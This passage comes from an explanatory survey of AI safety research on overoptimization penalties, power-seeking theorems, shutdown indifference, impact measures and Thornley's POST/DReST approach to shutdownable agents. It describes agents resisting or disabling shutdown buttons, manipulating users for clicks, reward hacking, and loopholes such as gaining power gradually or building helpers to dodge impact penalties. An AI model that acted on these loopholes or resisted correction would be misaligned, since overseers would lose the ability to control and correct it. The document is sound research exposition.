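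All these limits are relative to the base model, which developers trust because it imitates human writing. Cohen and colleagues show how this trust can be misplaced. Suppose a careful person would never take some action, but the imitation gives it a probability of one in a million. The imitation still matches the person very closely as measured by KL divergence. A model trained with a KL penalty can take the action occasionally and stay close to the imitation, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Best-of-n has the same weakness because it multiplies the imitation's probability of the action rather than the person's, which is zero.

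The main theorem of "RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. This fits the past exactly as well as ordinary behavior does, so the imitator must give it some probability, which depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the reward-maximizing plan while its KL divergence from the imitator stays no greater than about the length of that program. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relied on the same construction for its safety.

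Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained one copy to play a teacher, while another copy played a student. The teacher's reward, from 0 to 1, measured how positive the student's replies were. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, so they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student then did the same. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the 20 nats were used at the beginning, because after a few silent turns the base model assigned high probability to more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it moved partway toward the same behavior. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's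 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time.

A divergence of ten nats from the base model is enough for the trained model to always produce a kind of conversation that the base model produces once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the trained model had probably moved further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them. The result was harmless. It also did not test the whole theorem, because silence is a simple behavior whether or not it earns reward.

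The paper proposes replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 2 percent, 1 percent and zero, the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. If the true model of the person is in the set, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

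### Using several reward models

A more practical form of pessimism is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and discount answers on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The averages are equal, but a system that uses the lowest score ranks the second answer higher, because its score is less likely to be inflated by one model's mistake.

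Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the title of a paper from the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Using the lowest score in an ensemble does not protect against an error that all the members share. In the bird experiment with DivDis, two independently trained networks both learned the background, and reward models trained on the same data could likewise all learn that longer answers are better.

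*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to best-of-n by subtracting a penalty for uncertain responses from the reward model's score, and tests the method on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method again depends on the uncertainty measure assigning high uncertainty to the answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

### Chi-squared penalties

The other repair keeps a single reward model but replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's choices. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), so an answer that becomes a billion times as likely counts as only about 21. In the earlier example, where the harmful answer's probability rose from 10^−12 to 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

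A limit on chi-squared divergence still does not match the cap that best-of-n puts on each answer's probability. Best-of-16 has a chi-squared divergence of about 7.3, and a policy allowed the same divergence could raise the harmful answer's probability to about 2.7 in a million. That is far below the 7.6 percent possible under the equivalent KL limit, but far above the 16 in a trillion that best-of-16 allows.

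Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, gave this penalty a justification. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r in the situations the base policy encounters. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. A system that maximizes average speed stops cars on the highway's entrance ramps, so that traffic on the highway flows freely and the cars on the ramps never arrive. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

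true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

The divergence in this theorem compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just their choices within each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks close to the base policy if one compares only the doses, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Kosoy's quantilal control makes a similar comparison but limits the largest ratio between the two policies, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratios.

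Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. These are the median true rewards in three of them, with the first two in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Diabetes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no optimization | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

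For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so the last column compares only KL with chi-squared. Their difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the diabetes simulation, nearly all of the improvement came from counting situations, since a KL penalty that did so scored −48.9. In a simulated pandemic, a KL penalty gave the best result. The reported results also use the penalty strength that worked best for each method as judged by the true reward, which real developers would not have.

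*Correlated Proxies* cites Taylor's quantilizers and, on "mild" optimization, a 2020 republication of MIRI's agenda. It is one of the few mainstream machine learning papers to name the agenda as earlier work on the same problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the definition in *Correlated Proxies* and adds robust optimization, which plans for the worst case within a set of possibilities.

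Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reached the same penalty from the theory of offline reinforcement learning. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, they argue that KL penalties are too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. Their method changes one line of a common algorithm that learns directly from human comparisons. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy the model might adopt.

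Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the idea to answers from a finished model. They first prove that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. If the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers is ε², best-of-n can raise it to at most n·ε², because squared errors are never negative. The typical error can therefore rise to at most √n·ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, this limit is 0.2 for 16 samples and 1 for 400, so with 400 samples the scores may be worthless.

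Their alternative samples from

π(y) = π₀(y)·max(0, (R(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 11 times as likely, compared with up to 22,000 times under a KL penalty of the same strength. This is a cap on every answer, as a quantilizer has, though the paper does not cite quantilizers. Drawing more samples brings the program closer to this distribution without loosening the cap.

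They compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using a small Microsoft model and up to 8,192 samples. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 percent, while the new method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the new method by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant.

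### How much optimization the data support

Developers have to choose n, β or a KL budget somehow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the choice to the amount of human feedback. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a budget of K nats and M comparisons, they prove that the average true gain over the base model is at most

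σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Some method comes within a constant factor of this. Up to a point, a larger budget helps in proportion to its square root. Beyond roughly log(pM) nats, the comparisons contain no information that could justify further optimization, and the risk of exploiting errors grows.

An updated version of Gao's experiment tested the predicted effect of data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy reached under best-of-n sampling rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were free of noise, though plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Either way, returns diminish quickly.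 If √(log M) is right, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the theoretical gain by only about 40 percent.

Following this advice may maximize average quality, but it doesn't limit how much more likely a rare harm can become, as a quantilizer does. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the suggested budget is about 8 nats, equivalent to picking the best of roughly 8,000 samples, which could make a rare harm 8,000 times as likely. Under the scaling law, more data would justify a larger budget even if the hidden harm stayed just as bad. Aouad and colleagues do not cite quantilizers.

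### Limits in reasoning models and agents

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base model. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that best-of-n and similar methods were widely used in the later training of frontier models, citing DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues called a divergence budget the consensus recipe in research on overoptimization. These researchers' descriptions show that the methods were still standard in research. None of them gives the penalty or budget that a leading laboratory used for a 2026 reasoning model or agent, so it is unclear from them how tightly current laboratories apply the methods, or whether some have dropped them.

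There are reasons to expect looser limits for such systems. A gain of 5 standard deviations over the base model requires at least 12.5 nats under the formula above, so a small budget rules out very large improvements. A reward from a test suite or a proof checker may also look reliable enough to optimize without much restraint, although an agent may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. (Later experiments examine whether such training also teaches models to seek reward for its own sake.)

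The usual penalty is also weaker for agents than for chatbots giving single answers. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between penalizing choices and penalizing situations to matter once developers train language models over many turns or with tools. Small changes in each action can then lead to situations the base model would almost never reach. Cohen and colleagues found that longer conversations with the same total divergence budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to measure total divergence over a whole task. Even a strict-looking average of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over a task of 100,000 tokens.

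## Removing incentives to seek power or resist correction

Limiting optimization makes extreme plans less likely, but it doesn't remove the agent's reasons for choosing them. The last problem in MIRI's agenda, averting instrumental incentives, is how to remove the reasons that almost any goal creates, such as reasons to gather resources or avoid shutdown.

### Why many goals favor the same behavior

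Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any objective gives a capable agent reasons to protect its current goal from changes, avoid destruction, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them, and improve its own thinking. An agent that stops running or has its goal changed will not achieve its original goal. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turned the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. That goal does not involve people, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid using them as material.

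An agent may not pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for goals that leave out such values, as a misspecified goal may.

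*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains that MIRI's researchers decided against forbidding each kind of bad behavior because this leaves the system's incentive to misbehave in place. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. A system with the wrong goal gains by hiding this from programmers who would repair it. A penalty for deception does not remove that gain, so the system has reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Even if it finds none, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. The paper compares such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil.

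Another approach is to make the system uncertain about its goal. If it believes that only its operators know the right objective, it has a reason to let them correct it. Taylor and colleagues thought this could counteract the default incentives but not eliminate them, because the incentives return as soon as the system becomes confident of something false. For example, a system that concluded people ultimately value the sensation of pleasure might gather resources to give opiates to as many people as possible. It could still learn from people's objections which drugs work best, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

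The agenda asks for a way to let humans switch a system's objective such that the system

1. has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch,
2. has an incentive to preserve its ability to switch later, and
3. has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch.

Taylor and colleagues knew of no design that met all three conditions. They hoped a solution would extend to other incentives, such as the incentive to acquire computing power.

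### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically. Andrew Critch co-wrote both this paper and MIRI's agenda. The paper cites *Corrigibility* but not the agenda.

Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions R:

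POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the starting state's reward, which the agent cannot affect. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

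The main theorems concern which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other 18. With 1,000 states to settle in, it does best to avoid shutdown in 99.9 percent of arrangements. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many arrangements favor the first action as favor the second.

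In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal behavior in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. The claim that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture. Seeking power in the paper's sense is also not always optimal. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

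The theorems also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers do not choose rewards at random. Thorstad's main objection is that one can infer little about any particular agent from these arrangements. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would have made it do otherwise. Concluding that it might easily have had those other values requires a theory of how training produces values, which the model does not include.

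He also shows that the count depends on how the modeler defines the states. If the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Objecting that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally means giving up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

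Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorems in 2023 to trained agents facing new situations. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), their result assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces optimal behavior in the states it visited during training. Under this assumption, the agent learns nothing from training about the states it did not visit. Thorstad objects that a model which has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This is a fair criticism of the assumption, although the agents in CoinRun did learn a goal that failed when the coin moved.

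The theorems thus show that an agent will usually avoid shutdown when nothing connects its rewards to what its designers want. They do not address how often a nearly correct goal has the same result. Some of the concern does not depend on the theorems, because an agent that cares only about its task will usually do it better if it keeps running.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

One way to remove an AI's incentive to resist shutdown is to make it value shutdown exactly as much as continuing. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. Ordinarily, an AI that planned to defect would first take control of the detonator. If it valued the explosion as much as a successful defection, taking the detonator would complicate its plan and gain it nothing.

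Soares and colleagues studied a version with three steps. The agent takes an action a, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The agent's overall utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where the compensating term is

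f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from normal operation. If somebody presses its shutdown button, U_S gives it 1 unit for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. Without compensation, the agent therefore loses 9 units whenever the button is pressed. If the chance of a press is 50 percent, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of ½·10 + ½·1 = 5.5. If disabling the button uses up 2 units, the agent still gets 8, so it disables the button. Raising the reward for shutdown to 15 would instead give the agent an incentive to provoke its programmers into pressing the button.

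With compensation f = 10 − 1 = 9, shutting down after a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as normal operation. Disabling the button is still worth 8, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent also obeys the button, because carrying on after a press is worth only 0 + 9 = 9. If normal operation becomes worth 100, the compensation rises to 99 and shutting down after a press is still worth the same as normal operation. The programmers do not need to understand which outcomes score highly under U_N, which makes the method attractive when that function may be wrong.

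*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes three uses for indifference methods. Designers can make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it, make the agent behave as if an event could never happen, or move the agent smoothly from one reward function to another.

### Where indifference fails

The compensation has to account for what the agent could get by avoiding the state where somebody can press the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a naive version, which pays the agent whatever it would expect to receive after reaching that state, may leave it an incentive to avoid the state. If the agent expects 6 units after reaching the state and 10 from a route around it, a payment of 6 does not make the two routes equal.

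Soares and colleagues' version fixes this, but the agent will not spend any effort or resources to keep its shutdown system working. If it were writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it would write software that ignores the shutdown button, because making the machines stop when somebody presses the button takes slightly more work.

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation | Total in either case |
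|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |

Runaway machinery scores disastrously low under U_S, but the compensation cancels the whole loss. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, because doing so saves a hundredth of a unit. This violates the agenda's second condition, that the system should have an incentive to preserve its own correctability.

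The method also fails the third condition, because the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 units for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent calculates that building the arm is worth 10. An agent that could not reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its programmers would press it. The agent would also have a reason to stop them from pressing the button after what it considers good luck.

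Soares and colleagues thought that a different account of cause and effect might solve the coin-toss problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because compensating for losses after shutdown is central to the method. They also noted that shutdown is difficult to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped all its machines at once, but taking the building down safely could require it to keep running for days. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might find ways to undermine its indifference.

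Some philosophers have proposed giving an agent shutdown as its final goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, argue that if such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, and its developers would learn from the shutdown that it had dangerous abilities. Soares and colleagues object that an agent without access to its own switch could threaten or manipulate people until they shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it seems. Their agent would be safest if it could reach its switch, but its designers would then need another way to get useful work from it before it shut itself down.

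### Tracing incentives through a diagram

Utility indifference removes one incentive that its designers have already identified. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a method in *Agent Incentives* for finding such incentives from a *causal influence diagram*, which shows how an agent's decision affects its score. One node represents the decision, others represent the score, and the rest represent facts about the world. An arrow runs from each node to the nodes it directly affects.

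One example is a system that recommends posts and scores a point when a user clicks. The designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, not polarizing posts that change the user's opinions and make clicks easier to get. The diagram has arrows from posts to opinions, from opinions to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks. The user's original opinions also affect the later ones.

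An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can raise its score by using its decision to influence that variable. The graphical test is whether a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the score. Here a chain leads from posts through opinions to clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. No arrow leads from the posts to the user's *original* opinions, so the system has no incentive to influence those, even though it would benefit if they were different.

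One can measure how much of the score comes from changing users' opinions by comparing a post's actual clicks with the clicks it would get if those opinions had stayed the same. Suppose 40 percent of users click on a hobby post, which doesn't change their opinions. A polarizing post gets clicks from 50 percent, but only 30 percent would click if their opinions had stayed the same, so the other 20 points come from changing opinions. A system scored on actual clicks will choose the polarizing post.

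The designers can instead score the system on *predicted* clicks, using a model of users' original opinions. The hobby post then scores 40 and the polarizing post 30, so the system chooses the hobby post. In the new diagram, posts still affect opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the score. This removes the incentive to change opinions without requiring the designers to define or detect manipulation.

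Everitt and colleagues proved that their test is sound and complete for agents that make a single decision. If no chain of arrows exists, no optimal agent has the incentive, whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. If a chain does exist, the incentive is present for some possible numbers, though perhaps not for the actual ones.

Removing a system's incentive to cause an effect does not prevent the effect. If the polarizing post got clicks from 45 percent of users with unchanged opinions, the system would show it for that reason and polarize people anyway. But it would no longer seek out posts *because* they polarize. This should help most when a capable system can search a huge number of posts for the most manipulative one.

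### Objectives that leave out a path

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt generalized the predicted-clicks solution in 2022. Their *path-specific objectives* are for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to describe in a reward function, such as a person's opinions. The method works as follows:

1. The designers draw a causal diagram and mark the sensitive variables.
2. They choose a baseline for how those variables would develop without the agent's influence.
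3. They score each action by its effects along all the other paths, with the sensitive variables held at the baseline.

The recommender can still use information about a user's opinions to choose posts, but it gets no reward for clicks it gains by changing those opinions.

This method depends on the causal diagram and the numbers behind its arrows. Suppose polarizing posts also make users angry, and angry users click more. If the designers marked opinions in the diagram but left out anger, the system would still have an incentive to make people angry. The numbers have to be estimated, because nobody can observe how many clicks a post would have received if it had not changed anyone's opinions. Suppose the causal model attributes only 5 of the polarizing post's 50 points to changed opinions, when the true figure is 20. The post then scores 45 instead of 30, which beats the hobby post's 40,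 so the system chooses it and manipulates users again.

A diagram of clicks and opinions may be manageable, but for a general agent planning a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease, the designers would have to list every sensitive variable and trace every path by which the agent could affect it. The agenda's aim was a method that would also avert incentives nobody had foreseen.

### Impact measures and attainable utility

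Impact measures, the sixth problem in the agenda, were meant to limit side effects without anyone having to foresee and list them. Taylor and colleagues use the example of a system that should build a house for a homeless family without stripping materials from the neighbors' houses. An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein penalizes the system for differences between the world after it acts and the world as it would have been if it had done nothing. But the family living in its new house is also a difference, so the system could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out.

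Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed measuring changes in the agent's own abilities instead, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers give the agent a main reward R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with what they want. Let Q_i(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

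PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s),

where λ sets how cautious it is. A natural choice for SCALE is the sum of the Q_i(s, a₀), the agent's total ability if it does nothing.

Penalizing changes in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals discourages it from seeking power, because power makes it better at almost any such goal. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could achieve 10 units of each by doing nothing now. Ordinary work changes these figures to 9.5 and 10.2, for a penalty of 0.7/20, or 0.035. Disabling the off switch would let the agent run much longer and raise both figures to 30, for a penalty of 40/20, or 2. If the penalty's weight λ is 1, disabling the switch is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2 units of reward.

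The penalty counts increases as well as decreases. If it counted only decreases, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), penalizing absolute change helps avoid incentives to manipulate particular abilities or to preserve them.

The first experiments used small grid worlds, including one where the agent could finish its task by disabling an off switch. Agents with randomly generated auxiliary goals still behaved conservatively, which surprised the researchers because such goals contain no information about what people value. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.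 Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this as evidence that the method scales to complex environments. But these agents were far too weak to look for loopholes in the penalty.

Stuart Armstrong found a theoretical loophole in the penalty. It measures only what the agent itself can do, so the agent could build a powerful helper that pursues the main reward and also restrains the agent. The agent's own abilities would then stay about the same, keeping the penalty low while the helper took over. Utility indifference has a similar weakness because it gives an agent no reason to make its helpers obey the shutdown button.

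An agent can also reduce its total penalty by gaining power gradually. In the example above, tripling the agent's abilities in one step incurs a penalty of 2. If the agent instead increases them by 10 percent at a time, the penalty for each step is about 0.1 because SCALE grows along with its abilities. Twelve steps more than triple them for a total penalty of about 1.2. Designers could use a fixed scale, but they would then have to decide how much power is too much for every situation the agent might face.

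The penalty measures only changes in the agent's abilities. A family moving into their new house hardly changes what the agent can do, so the agent has little reason to keep them out. But the penalty also doesn't discourage harm to people that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. If a cheap building material slowly poisoned the family, the agent's attainable utilities might not change at all.

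### No preference about how long to run

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different solution to the shutdown button problem, which he takes from Soares and colleagues. He wants agents that shut down when somebody presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently.

Thornley first proved that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will try to control whether their shutdown button is pressed. One of his six conditions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to reach them. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will try to cause one.

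Thornley's solution is to let the agent prefer one course of events, or *trajectory*, to another only if both last equally long. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent that collects coins would prefer three coins to two in a five-day run, but would have no preference between a five-day run with three coins and a two-day run with one.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If a person is exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar a year for one of them settles the choice. But someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music usually still cannot after the law firm adds a dollar. Utility indifference requires a compensating term to keep two values exactly equal as circumstances change, while POST needs no such term because it relies on a lack of preference.

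Together with some further conditions, POST implies that an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the agent can either leave the shutdown button alone or spend a tenth of a coin to make a press less likely.

| Action | Chance of an early shutdown | Coins if shut down early | Coins if not | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 50% | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
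| Interfere with it | 10% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

An ordinary agent interferes because 2.7 is more than 2.0. The POST agent compares the actions separately for each run length. Interfering is worse by a tenth of a coin whether the run is short or long, so the agent leaves the button alone. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, it does not plan as if a press were impossible, and it still tries to do well before a shutdown.

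Some of the earlier difficulties may return. An agent that won't sacrifice anything to make shutdown less likely won't sacrifice anything to keep it possible either, so it has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair the button, or at least to tell somebody it was broken. An agent that ignores the probability of each run length might also arrange to be shut down after bad luck, as in the coin toss, because its long runs would then look better on average. Whether it does so depends on how much the bad luck worsens its short runs.

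Thorstad's first objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once a human asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also consider ignoring the request bad in itself. He adds that such an agent need not be perfectly aligned, since a dog can sometimes disobey its owner without seriously harming him.

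This is a good reply to the claim that all competent agents will resist shutdown. It is less reassuring when the goal is misspecified, because it relies on the agent giving human wishes enough weight, and the hedge is meant to protect people when the goal gets that weight wrong. The system that aimed to put everyone on opiates could understand a request to stop and still have no reason to honor it.

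Thorstad's second objection is that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step run, or press a button that adds three steps and lets it collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button. The intended POST agent, which researchers have since tried to train, chooses between the two lengths at random, and would do so even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares it to somebody who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he has not paid his taxes. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores how its choices affect the length of its run.

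How much a system loses by having no incentive to prolong its own operation depends on its job. A system that answers questions or writes software within a fixed period loses little. An agent that maintains a power station for years benefits from an incentive to keep itself working, so a designer who used POST would need people or other machines to keep the agent running.

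## Testing whether trained agents lack instrumental incentives

The proof that a POST agent would leave its shutdown button alone matters in practice only if someone can train an agent to have such preferences. Few proposals for making agents accept shutdown have been tested on trained agents. An early exception is *safe interruptibility*, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016. It relies on learning algorithms that never reward an agent for avoiding an interruption. When Jan Leike and colleagues tested it in a small grid world in 2017, an agent trained with a suitable algorithm allowed shutdown, but one trained with A2C, a common algorithm that lacks this property, learned to resist. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an agent might resist shutdown in new situations even if it was never rewarded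 for doing so in training.

### Rewarding a mix of run lengths

Thornley's group designed a reward called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories", to train POST into an agent. The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. The game ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. Training works as follows:

1. The agent plays 64 games in a row on the same grid, with no memory of the earlier ones.
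2. The program divides the value of the agent's coins by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The best short game and the best long game therefore both score 1.
3. The program multiplies this score by λ^(N − (i − 1)/k). Here i is the number of the current game, N is how many earlier games had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

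Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has just played two long games. The multiplier for a third long game is 0.9, and for a short one 1.11. An agent that always chose the long game would be earning less than 4 percent of its score by the 64th game. The agent cannot alternate, which would score well, because it does not remember its previous choice. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

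In the main grid, an ordinary agent learned to press the button nearly every time, because the extra moves let it reach a coin worth 3. The DReST agent pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 in long games and a coin worth 2 in short ones. The DReST agent scored 0.99 and the ordinary agent 0.20 on *neutrality*, which measures how randomly an agent chooses the game's length and has a maximum of 1 here. The DReST agent scored 0.90 and the ordinary agent 0.94 on *usefulness*, the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the length it chose.

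Usefulness in this sense does not include the loss that Thorstad objects to. Even if both agents play perfectly, the DReST agent averages 2.5 per game and the ordinary agent 3. Designers of a real system also may not know the most it could achieve at each length, in which case they could not do the division in step 2. In a separate experiment, the researchers skipped the division and varied the value of one coin from one hundredth to 100 times the value of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other.

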